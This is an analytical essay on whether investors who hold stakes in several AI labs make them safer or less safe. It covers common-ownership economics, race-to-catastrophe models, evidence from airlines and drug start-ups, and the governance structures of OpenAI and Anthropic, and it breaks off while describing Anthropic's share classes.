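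Later writers applied the same logic to harms such as pollution, where it sounds more attractive. In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), James Hawley and Andrew Williams called large pension funds and similar institutions "universal owners" because they own part of almost the whole economy. If a factory saves money by polluting a river, a universal owner gains as a shareholder in the factory but loses as a shareholder in the businesses downstream. "Externalities and the Common Owner" (2020), by the law professor Madison Condon, applies the argument to climate change. A fund with shares across the economy may lose more from global warming than it earns from oil companies, so it could profit by pressing those companies to cut emissions even if doing so reduced their profits.

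Jeffrey Gordon reaches a similar conclusion in "Systematic Stewardship" by thinking about risk. Diversification protects a fund against the failure of any one company, but not against events that hit the whole market. Gordon therefore argues that index funds should spend more effort on dangers such as climate change, financial crises and social instability, and less on how individual companies are run.

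A serious AI accident could belong on Gordon's list. A universal owner, such as a pension fund that holds banks, hospitals and power companies, has a reason to prevent an accident that would damage those holdings, even if a rival lab would gain from it. But most of the labs' large backers are not universal owners. If a venture firm's main holdings are OpenAI and Anthropic, owning both gives it an extra reason to prevent an accident at one only if the accident would also hurt the other.

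### How owners' interests reach a lab's managers

An investor's other holdings change what a lab does only if the lab's managers take them into account. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out a framework that separates an owner's share of a company's profits from its control weight, which is how much the managers take that owner's interests into account. Suppose the managers of lab 1 try to please their owners, each in proportion to its control weight. They then maximize

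P₁ + wP₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the profits of lab 1 and its rival, and w is how much a dollar of the rival's profit counts compared with a dollar of the lab's own. The weight is

w = Σ c₁s₂ ÷ Σ c₁s₁

For each owner, c₁ is its control weight at lab 1, and s₁ and s₂ are its shares of the two labs' profits. Σ means the sum over all owners. If nobody with influence at lab 1 owns any of the rival, w is zero and lab 1's managers ignore what happens to the rival. If each owner with influence holds equal shares of both labs, w is 1 and the labs behave like two divisions of one company.

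In an invented example, a shortcut earns a lab $10 billion, including $6 billion from customers it takes from its rival, but adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost each lab $300 billion. The lab can expect to gain $7 billion, which is $10 billion minus 1 percent of $300 billion. Its rival can expect to lose $9 billion, with $6 billion from lost customers and $3 billion from the accident risk, so together the two labs can expect to lose $2 billion. By the formula, managers will refuse the shortcut only if w is above 7/9, or about 0.78.

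A fund with 10 percent of the shares and votes in each lab might bring w that high, but that depends heavily on who owns the other 90 percent. The table assumes that control weights match votes and that no other investor owns shares in both labs.

| Owners of the other 90% of each lab | Weight on the rival's profit | What the shortcut is worth to the managers |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 0.01 | $6.9 billion |
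| 90 owners with 1% each | 0.53 | $2.3 billion |
| 900 owners with 0.1% each | 0.92 | −$1.3 billion |

The fund owns the same amount in every row, though its influence depends on who else owns shares. It has almost no effect when it faces one dominant owner, and by the formula it nearly controls the lab when every other owner is tiny. *Common Ownership in America*, by Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, reports a similar pattern among large American companies, where the calculated weight a company puts on its rivals' profits depends heavily on how much of the company small individual investors hold.

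The last row is hard to believe. A fund with a tenth of the votes doesn't normally get managers to value a competitor's profit at 92 cents on the dollar just because the other shareholders are scattered. The weakness is in the control weights, which nobody can observe directly. A presentation in the New York State Bar Association's *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019) says economists know how to analyze these cases in theory but can't measure control very well. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019), O'Brien, one of the framework's two inventors, also calls the link between ownership and control unsettled.

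Anthropic, at least, is close to the first row. Its founders, who hold most of the votes, and the trust that chooses most of its directors have no obvious reason to care about OpenAI's or Google's profits, so w should be near zero even if many of its investors also own shares in a rival.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google owns all of Gemini and 13.4 percent of Anthropic. If it owned no Anthropic shares, it would expect to gain $7 billion by taking the shortcut with Gemini at Anthropic's expense. With its stake, it would also bear 13.4 percent of Anthropic's $9 billion loss, or about $1.2 billion, which would leave a gain of about $5.8 billion. Google would have to own about 78 percent of Anthropic before the shortcut stopped being profitable.

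The stake makes Google a little more careful. Without it, the shortcut is profitable as long as the added chance of an accident is below 3.3 percent, and with it the limit drops to 2.7 percent. But the stake discourages Google from competing with Anthropic more than from taking risks, because about two-thirds of the $1.2 billion comes from the customers Anthropic would lose and only a third from the accident.

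Google's stake in Anthropic doesn't give Anthropic a matching reason to count Gemini's losses, because Google's shares carry no vote and its control weight there is therefore zero. If Anthropic could take the same shortcut, it would expect to gain $7 billion and wouldn't consider the $9 billion that Google stood to lose.

Giving Google votes in Anthropic would solve only part of this problem and could harm competition. If Google alone controlled Anthropic while owning 13.4 percent of it, Google would gain 13.4 cents from each dollar of Anthropic's profit and a full dollar from each dollar of Gemini's. In the formula, w would then be 1 ÷ 0.134, or about 7.5. Anthropic's managers would refuse the shortcut, but they would also refuse almost anything else that took customers from Gemini. In Salop and O'Brien's framework, control over a rival combined with a small financial stake in it can harm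 competition more than a full merger would. Google would still take the shortcut with Gemini, because its control over Anthropic doesn't change the $5.8 billion.

By contrast, a fund that owned 1 percent of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with votes in each, would have a reason to vote against the shortcut at either lab. If one lab took it, the fund would gain $70 million there and lose $90 million at the other. The common-owner view is about investors like this one, with balanced holdings and a say in both companies.

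Amazon's stakes are far from balanced, at 14.6 percent of Anthropic and 1.8 percent of OpenAI. If Anthropic took the shortcut at OpenAI's expense, Amazon would gain about $860 million on the two stakes combined. If OpenAI took it at Anthropic's expense, Amazon would lose about $1.2 billion. Leaving its cloud business aside, Amazon therefore has a reason to ask for more caution at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Microsoft, whose stakes are weighted toward OpenAI, has the opposite preference. Each investor would like more caution from the lab in which it has less at stake, much as each lab would like more caution from its rival.

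### What an owner of every lab would do

The shortcut example involves a single decision, but AI labs make such decisions repeatedly while watching one another, and economists have modeled the resulting race. The question became more practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier," or slowing the development of AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). A lab that slows down alone may lose customers, so we can't infer what the companies will do from their leaders' agreement in principle.

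*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), presents an early model in which teams trade safety for speed. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety it gave up. The model's "enmity" parameter measures how much a team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, while at zero it is equally happy whoever succeeds and has no reason to cut corners. Owning part of a rival should work like lower enmity, since the loser gets something when the rival wins, although the paper doesn't discuss shareholdings. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that teams in this model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't watch one another and respond.

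*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, lists five things that make it easier for labs to cooperate on safety: trust, a shared gain from cooperating, a shared loss if nobody does, little to lose if a rival breaks its word, and little to gain from breaking one's own. Shares in a rival should help with all of these except perhaps trust. The amount of help depends on the size of the stake, and Google's exposes it to 13.4 cents of each dollar its rival gains or loses.

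A more recent model allows a rough estimate of what common ownership could achieve. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

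In Gan's model, labs race for two reasons that wouldn't apply to someone who owned them all. The first is the contest for a commercial prize, which an early lab is more likely to win, at the others' expense. The second is the shared hazard that each lab creates for everyone. With three labs, each suffers only a third of the loss that its own speed may cause, so it ignores the other two-thirds.

Gan asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it. The answer for a racing lab is

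Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The danger is a cumulative one that adds up the monthly risk over the whole race. With Gan's numbers, a racing lab demands a cut of 8.3 percent for each month of delay. Labs under a common rule that sets the same speed for all would accept a cut of just r, or 0.25 percent. The shared hazard adds 0.5 points to the common rule's figure and the contest adds 7.5.

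As a result, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. The chance would be 12 percent if the contest disappeared but each lab still ignored the harm to the others, and 33 percent if the contest remained but each lab counted all the danger from its own research. Removing the contest first therefore closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after labs already count all the danger closes only 39 percent. Which of the two reasons matters more depends on the order, but the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap on average.

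Gan takes the 75 percent assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan assumes 25 percent instead, the common rule cuts the chance to 3.8 percent, and on average the shared hazard explains slightly more of the difference than the contest does.

Gan's labs have no owners in common, but the common rule is what a single owner of all three would choose if it had to set one speed for all of them. Partial ownership is easy to add. If each lab counted a fraction w of each rival's payoff alongside its own, the cut in danger it demanded would become

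[Nr + κ(N − 1)π(1 − w)] ÷ [1 + (N − 1)w]

A higher w lowers the numerator, because a prize taken from a part-owned rival is worth less. It also raises the denominator, because the lab counts more of the harm it may do to the others. If every lab gave its rivals the weight that Google gives Anthropic (w = 0.134), the figure would fall from 8.3 to 5.7 percent. By Gan's results, the chance of catastrophe would then be between 53 and 75 percent. At w = 0.5, the figure would be about 2.3 percent and the chance of catastrophe would be a little below 33 percent. So the effect could be large, but only with weights much higher than the known stakes are likely to produce.

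The model also suggests that a common owner would reduce the risk far more by getting every lab to slow down than by getting them to do more safety research. If it persuaded every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the owner instead persuaded only one lab to slow to the common rule's pace, the other two would slow down only partly. The chance of catastrophe would then fall to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule brings. An investor with a seat on only one lab's board is in roughly this position.

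Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about one lab's example. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and with more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors also find that with enough firms in the market, each keeps racing even when it expects the result to be worse than nothing. A disaster would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so each may as well stay in and try to win. An owner of all the firms would have no such reason to continue. The three find that consolidation can help in some circumstances, and common ownership is a weak form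 of consolidation.

Fudenberg and Koh find that AI companies may slow down for safety even without a common owner. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when that risk is low, but when it is high, the leader stops and waits for safety research to catch up, purely to protect its own profits. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

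A modest common owner might be most useful in that middle range. It would only have to help each lab believe that the other would hold back, not outweigh either lab's interests. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. An investor who saw both labs' plans could in principle reassure them, but OpenAI limits what it tells investors who are active at a competitor, which makes this harder.

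None of these models includes investors with shares in more than one lab. They suggest that full coordination would make the labs much safer, which gives some support to the common-owner view, but they don't show whether owning a few percent of each lab would lead to any of that coordination.

Common ownership could also make products less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies companies that build on the same AI model, such as travel agencies with chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice. A company that makes its chatbot more reliable lowers its costs and wins customers from the others. Competition therefore leads the companies to invest more in safety than would maximize their profits as a group. An owner of all of them would want less, because it gains nothing when customers move from one to another. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.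 Still, rivalry between labs may produce more of the kinds of safety that customers notice and pay for than a common owner would.

### Evidence from other industries

The best-known evidence comes from US airlines. In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu used the O'Brien-Salop framework to measure how much the airlines on each route shared the same large shareholders, and compared fares on the same route as that overlap changed. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by about 3 to 7 percent on the average route. Because investors might buy airline shares when they expect fares to rise, the study also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which combined two large sets of airline shares for reasons that had little to do with fares on any particular route. Fares rose more on the routes that the merger affected most.

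Other economists dispute the result. The measure of common ownership depends on airlines' market shares as well as their shareholders, and demand and costs affect both market shares and fares. O'Brien and Waehrer (2018), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, conclude that the effect is not well established. Their employer, the consultancy Bates White, describes the problem as a significant risk of false positives. O'Brien, Waehrer and two colleagues had also analyzed airline data and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone reexamined the original result in 2022 and traced the correlation to the market shares, not to who owned or controlled the airlines.

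Even if the original estimate is right, the effect is small. A fare increase of a few percent, after large investors have bought into nearly every airline, suggests weights far below the 0.5 or more that would transform Gan's race. The estimate also concerns prices, and an AI lab could charge more for its models without testing them any better.

It is unclear how the owners would have raised fares, since nobody has shown that BlackRock discusses ticket prices with airlines. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz proposed an explanation in 2023. They found that top managers' pay depends less on their own company's performance where common ownership is greater, which gives managers less reason to compete for market share. This explanation fits AI labs poorly, because they pay staff heavily in their own shares, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's employees get rich when the other lab does well.

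Shareholder votes offer more direct evidence of voice. He, Huang and Zhao (2019) studied how mutual funds voted on shareholder proposals to change how companies govern themselves. They compared funds voting on the same proposal at the same company, which rules out the possibility that some companies attract both common owners and better proposals. Funds with larger holdings in the company's competitors were more likely to support the proposal. Managers were also more likely to lose the vote when such funds held more of the shares. The paper's explanation is that better governance at one company pushes its competitors to improve theirs, so an investor in all of them gains more from a successful vote.

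Something similar could happen with safety practices. If one lab agreed to let outside evaluators test its models, others might find it harder to refuse, and an investor in several labs would benefit from each one that agreed. But the funds in the study had votes, whereas Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares have none, and OpenAI's shareholders have no public proposals to vote on.

Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied venture-capital firms that had backed competing drug start-ups, which is the closest case to that of the AI labs. They followed individual drug projects and found that when one start-up pulled ahead, investors it shared with a lagging competitor tended to hold back the competitor's project, withhold money, or steer the competitor toward different research. The effect was stronger when the projects were more alike and when the investor owned more of the companies. They interpret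 this as investors avoiding paying twice for the same research.

The study is good evidence that venture investors in a research race sometimes act in their combined interest at the expense of one of their companies. If AI investors did the same, they would stop funding the lab that had fallen behind. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs racing and 75 percent with three, so cutting that funding might reduce the risk even if no investor did it for safety reasons.

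So far AI investors have done the reverse. As Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026, shared investors put more money into Anthropic, but OpenAI still raised $11 billion in November. A drug start-up may depend on one or two venture firms for its next year of research, whereas OpenAI has too many other backers for venture firms to cut off its funding, even if they wanted to.

### Harm to people who own no shares

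The main objection to the common-owner view is based on limited liability, the rule that a shareholder can lose no more than its shares are worth. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. An investor in every AI lab has a reason to prevent damage to the labs, but most of the damage from a serious accident might fall on other people.

Suppose the accident in the earlier example would cost everyone else $3 trillion, on top of the $300 billion it would cost each of the two labs, for a total of $3.6 trillion. A lab with no stake in its rival counts one-twelfth of that total when it decides whether to take the shortcut, while an owner of both labs counts one-sixth.

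A common owner is still much more careful than the lab would be on its own. The lab would take the shortcut if the chance of an accident were below 3.3 percent. The owner of both labs gains only $4 billion from the shortcut, because the other $6 billion of the lab's gain comes from the other lab, and it would lose $600 billion in an accident. It therefore accepts a chance of at most 0.67 percent. If the shortcut is also worth $4 billion to society as a whole, society should accept at most 0.11 percent, about a sixth of what the common owner accepts.

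Larger disasters widen the gap, since shareholders' losses stop growing once the labs are bankrupt. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models an AI race between countries, which can lose far more from failure than the money they invested. A company's shareholders can't lose more than their investment on those shares.

Universal owners would bear some of the wider harm themselves, because they own much of what an accident would damage. Suppose half of the $3 trillion falls on listed companies. A pension fund with 1 percent of every company, including the labs, would lose $15 billion on its other shares and $6 billion on the labs. That $21 billion is 58 percent of a 1 percent share of the total harm. The fund would accept at most a 0.19 percent chance of an accident, which is close to what society should accept, but it would still ignore people's health, their wages and anything else that no company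 owns.

The managers of such a fund have less incentive than its savers to push for safety. A manager that charges 0.1 percent a year would lose $21 million in annual fees if its savers lost $21 billion. It may also worry about offending large companies whose pension business it wants.

Few of the labs' influential investors are universal owners. The sovereign wealth fund GIC is the nearest example among Anthropic's backers. Index funds will probably come to own more of Anthropic, but its founders can outvote them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have much larger stakes, and accidents elsewhere in the economy would affect them mainly through their customers. Index funds also own large parts of these four companies and could try to influence the labs through them. But Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could outvote the funds because they hold a majority of the votes in its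 parent company.

The objection is weakest for a catastrophe that would destroy the labs along with everything else. Gan counts only losses to the labs themselves, and the owner of all three would still stretch an 18-month race to 69 months, because it could lose everything it owned. Fudenberg and Koh also have firms slow down just to protect their profits, and note that counting losses to society would make restraint even easier. An investor's financial reason to slow the labs down depends on believing in the danger, so it is strong for someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 75 percent and absent for someone who thinks the chance is negligible.

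The objection is strongest for harm that a lab would survive. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, but the lab may lose very little. Askell and colleagues argue that companies underinvest in safety when the harm falls on people who aren't their customers, unless lawsuits or regulators make the companies pay. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in early 2026, although a few governments had begun to turn some of them into law. Where nobody makes the lab pay, an investor in every lab has no more financial reason to prevent the harm than an investor in one.

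AI labs could have an interest in one another's safety without common ownership. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that developers could set up a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and use it to set minimum standards and police each other. American nuclear power companies did something comparable after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, founding an institute to inspect one another's plants. Each lab in the mutual would have a reason to want its rivals to be careful, because it would help pay for their accidents, but it would still have every reason to compete with them, since it would get no share of their profits. But the insurer would have little to pay out unless the law first made labs liable for the harm they cause.

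## The view that weak investors do safety no harm

The dilution view and the common-owner view both assume that a lab would be safer if the right investors had more say. The insulation view instead holds that investors with influence will usually use it against safety measures. Investors have to seek returns, since a venture firm has promised to make its clients' money grow and Amazon's managers answer to Amazon's own shareholders. Safety measures often reduce a lab's revenue or slow it down, because testing delays a release and limits on use turn some customers away. If investors are weak, the founders, trustees or nonprofit in charge have more room to put safety first.

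Fried and Reiter (2026) criticize this reasoning in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, but they clearly set out the beliefs behind it. These are that a company should serve society as well as its owners, that investor-appointed directors can't be trusted to run it that way, and that independent "guardians" can. They use "guardian" to mean someone who can override investors for the sake of the company's mission.

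### How an investor could make a lab less safe

Weiss (2026) gives a worked example in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. A start-up depends on a single investor, and the people who control the start-up care only about society's interest. A new safety feature would raise the product's value to society by 10 but make it less profitable. The investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the start-up releases the product immediately. Losing that funding would close the start-up.

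| Product's value to society without the feature | With the feature | What happens without the threat | What happens under the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | The start-up adds the feature and releases (15) | It releases without the feature (5) |
| −5 | 5 | The start-up adds the feature and releases (5) | It closes (0) |
| −15 | −5 | It releases nothing (0) | It closes (0) |

In the first row, the controllers reasonably give in because a product worth 5 to society is better than no product, although the threat has left society 10 worse off.

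The threat works only because the start-up can't get money elsewhere. If another investor offered the same sum without the condition, the controllers would add the feature in the first two cases. A lab with hundreds of backers is roughly in that position. People who hold the dilution view worry that it can turn down a fund that insists on outside evaluation, but it can just as easily turn down one that insists on an early release.

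Spreading money across labs may also change what an investor asks for. Venture firms expect most of their companies to fail and rely on a few enormous successes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that this gives them a reason to encourage risky strategies. Suppose a shortcut has a 90 percent chance of raising a lab's value by 20 percent and a 10 percent chance of destroying the lab. On average, the shortcut raises the lab's value by 8 percent. Someone with everything invested in the lab might refuse a 10 percent chance of ruin, but a fund with only 5 percent of its money there would probably want the lab to go ahead. That changes if the lab's failure would also hurt the fund's other holdings, as the common-owner view expects.

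### The argument in the labs' own statements

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it decided that it needed billions of dollars and created what it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion.

Investors and employees also had to sign agreements that OpenAI's charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. To avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritize safety, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if that left its investors with little or nothing.

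The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a vehicle for investing in OpenAI, opens by warning investors that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to make one. OpenAI also told investors on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation," according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

The cap probably restrained investors less than the warning suggests. Weiss notes that some critics thought it was too high to matter. He also points out that a cap on returns from shares does little to restrain a strategic investor, which can profit by selling computing power to the lab or getting early access to its technology.

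Anthropic made a fuller case in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* in September 2023. It observed that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, which gives directors a strong reason to put stockholders' finances first. Customers and workers can at least bargain with the company, but the general public can't, even when the company's decisions harm it. Anthropic expected AI to cause unusually large harms of this kind.

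Anthropic had already become a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public's interests against stockholders' returns. But the law doesn't require them to do so, and the public can't make them. Anthropic therefore created the trust that now chooses most of its directors. One of the trust's jobs would be to make sure the company's leaders had a reason to check new models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else.

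Anthropic's case for insulation from investors was mainly about rare decisions with extreme stakes, which makes it easier to defend than the general claim that investors push against safety. The company said that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in day-to-day decisions, and it created a board seat for its newer investors at the same time as the trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

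OpenAI found that its structure made it harder to raise money. In December 2024, it wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." Some investors had already written this into a contract. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI had raised that autumn would turn into debt unless it became a more traditional for-profit company without profit caps. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* gives the deadline as two years.

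In May 2025 Altman told employees that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure," according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. The campaign Not For Private Gain objected that the plan would leave directors with no duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests. But the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors when the change took effect that October.

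The 2024 round is good evidence for the insulation view. The reported terms penalized OpenAI for keeping a structure meant to put its mission ahead of investors' returns, though they didn't require it to test its models less. The round also counts against the view that small investors are harmless. A fund that supplied 2 percent of the $6.6 billion could not have forced a restructuring alone, but it shared with the other investors a condition that covered the whole sum.

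### Whether weak investors help or just don't matter

The insulation view has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version holds that dilution helps safety because it removes pressure to cut corners. The weaker version holds that dilution makes no difference to safety because investors never asked for safety anyway.

Records of what investors requested would help to separate the stronger claim from the weaker one. If investors urged labs to release models sooner, and the labs with the weakest investors were the ones that refused, that would support the stronger claim. If investors asked for neither more safety nor less, that would support the weaker one. It would count against both claims if investors had asked for more testing and a lab had ignored them because it had other backers.

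At least one investor may have asked a lab to take more care. The headline of The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* suggests that Amazon's chief executive was worried about a model from Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested billions. But Amazon is also Anthropic's supplier and reseller, so Jassy may not have been acting as a shareholder.

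Another test would be to follow one lab while its investors gained or lost power. Other things being equal, OpenAI should have become less careful after its 2025 restructuring if the stronger claim is true, and its practices should have stayed the same if the weaker claim is true. But OpenAI's competitors, finances and models were also changing, so the effect of the restructuring would be hard to isolate.

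Comparing labs is harder still, because there are so few. Andrew Goldblatt's paper *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, which LexBlog summarizes, contrasts how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the Pentagon's demands in February 2026. Anthropic visibly resisted and OpenAI did not, even though OpenAI had more elaborate protections for its mission. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leaders rather than its corporate form. This is slight evidence against the stronger claim, though the pressure came from a government, not investors.

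### Founders and employees are owners too

A lab whose investors have little power still has employees who own equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against ordinary shareholders when the greater danger came from "superstakeholders," meaning employees and suppliers who own equity and whom the lab can't do without. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. They had a lot to lose from anything that slowed the company down, and they could threaten to leave, as nearly all of them did when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

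Hedging makes this objection stronger. A fund with equal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic loses little when a delay sends customers from one to the other. An OpenAI engineer whose savings are in OpenAI shares has nothing to offset the loss. If shared investors lose influence and employees gain it, more of the power over the lab goes to people who profit only if that lab wins. Employees also have more to lose from an accident that would ruin the lab, so they may be more careful about that risk.

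One remedy is to give employees more shares if the lab meets its safety goals. *Amoral Drift* discusses this but raises two difficulties. Somebody has to measure safety, and such awards typically pay out after three years, while some dangers might take decades to appear.

The founders may not use their freedom for safety either. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Companies write such filings for prospective shareholders, so this one may understate how cautious Anthropic would be. Still, if Mowshowitz is right, competition restricts the founders even though no outside shareholder can outvote them. Fried and Reiter expect the same across the industry, because labs without guardians will rush to take any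 profitable opportunity that a guarded lab gives up.

### A lab that answers to nobody

The usual worry about guardians is that they will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, because they are "answerable to nobody but themselves." Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel, against the directors' wishes.

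Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman, after which most of the directors who had dismissed him left. But the guardians in both cases may have failed because they had too little protection from the owners, rather than too much. Unilever could reverse its directors' decision, and OpenAI's employees and backers could reverse the board's.

Weiss's objection about competence is harder to answer. Independent directors may have no financial reason to ignore a danger, but they know less about the technology than the founders do. They might miss a serious risk or block a safe product, and weakening investors would not correct either mistake.

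Anthropic tried to keep its trustees accountable by letting a large enough majority of stockholders overrule them. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried's prediction that the trustees will back off if investors strongly object. Large stockholders can also go to court to enforce the trust's terms, but *Amoral Drift* points out that they would presumably sue trustees who harmed the company, not those who let it take profitable risks. These arrangements make the trustees answer to investors, so they protect the public only when investors want what the public needs.

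### Influence without votes

A lab that will need more money has to consider what investors think, even if their shares carry no votes. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* describes a 2025 memo about taking money from Gulf states, in which Dario Amodei acknowledged this. He wanted the investments to be "purely financial," so that the investors would have no leverage, but he also wrote that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give them "some soft power."

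This kind of influence could favor safety, but it need not. Investors could refuse to fund a lab that had cut its testing short, but in the clearest example so far, OpenAI's 2024 round, they wanted a more conventional company. Competition among investors has also weakened their position. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) reports that investors in sought-after AI companies often accept narrower protections. For example, an investor that put in $100 million might be able to veto a sale of the company only if the sale paid it less than $300 million, three times its money. Founders who can get such terms can also resist investors' demands for more or less testing.

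### Whether investors put a price on safety failures

If a safety failure lowers a lab's value, investors have a financial reason to prevent it, and the insulation view is at least partly wrong about whether they push for or against safety. Failures can be expensive. By June 2026 OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to self-harm and violence, according to Gioino. The Information reported that a government order that month forced Anthropic to suspend customers' access to its latest models three days after releasing them.

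Investors' contracts show some concern about legal risk. Orrick's *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026) says that the standard documents of the American and British venture-capital associations now include warranties about AI, reflecting investors' growing attention to AI governance, the use of data and compliance with regulations. A warranty is a company's formal assurance that something is true, and investors can usually claim damages if it is false. This gives a start-up a reason to check that it has followed the law, but it doesn't necessarily give a frontier lab a reason to test for dangers that no law covers.

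Stock market investors may even value a company less for committing to safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June 2026 that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation "could cause some investors to discount the stock." Axios also expected most institutions to buy into all the big AI companies, much as an index fund would. If they do, safer labs won't get more of their money for being safer.

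Limited liability also caps how much investors can lose from a failure. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who imagines a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and causes $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Shareholders could lose at most 16 percent of the damage.

Investors are most likely to help prevent harms that lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The case for shielding a lab from investors is stronger for catastrophes, which were the focus of Anthropic's own argument.

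### Three questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement depends on what rights investors' stakes give them. An investor with no vote, no board seat and no contractual say over a lab's safety practices has little formal power to lose by also backing the lab's rivals.

Both views also depend on which way investors push when safety and business conflict. The dilution view matters only if investors would sometimes ask a lab to be more careful. The stronger insulation claim holds only if they ask for less care, and the weaker one holds only if they don't ask for more.

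A small shareholder may have no influence alone but a good deal as part of a group, as OpenAI's 2024 funding round showed. The common-owner view depends most heavily on investors acting together, because a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. But investors who ask several labs to slow down at once may run into competition law.

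## What rights the stakes carry

An investor can influence a lab by voting for directors, putting someone on the board, using contractual rights to a say in decisions, or attaching conditions to money it has yet to pay. The lab's charter and contracts determine which of these an investor can do. Companies usually keep such documents private, but Anthropic had to publish many of its own to list its shares, so outsiders can check its investors' rights much more closely than those of OpenAI's investors.

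### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic described five classes of stock in the registration statement that it filed on October 26, 2026.

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic investors such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
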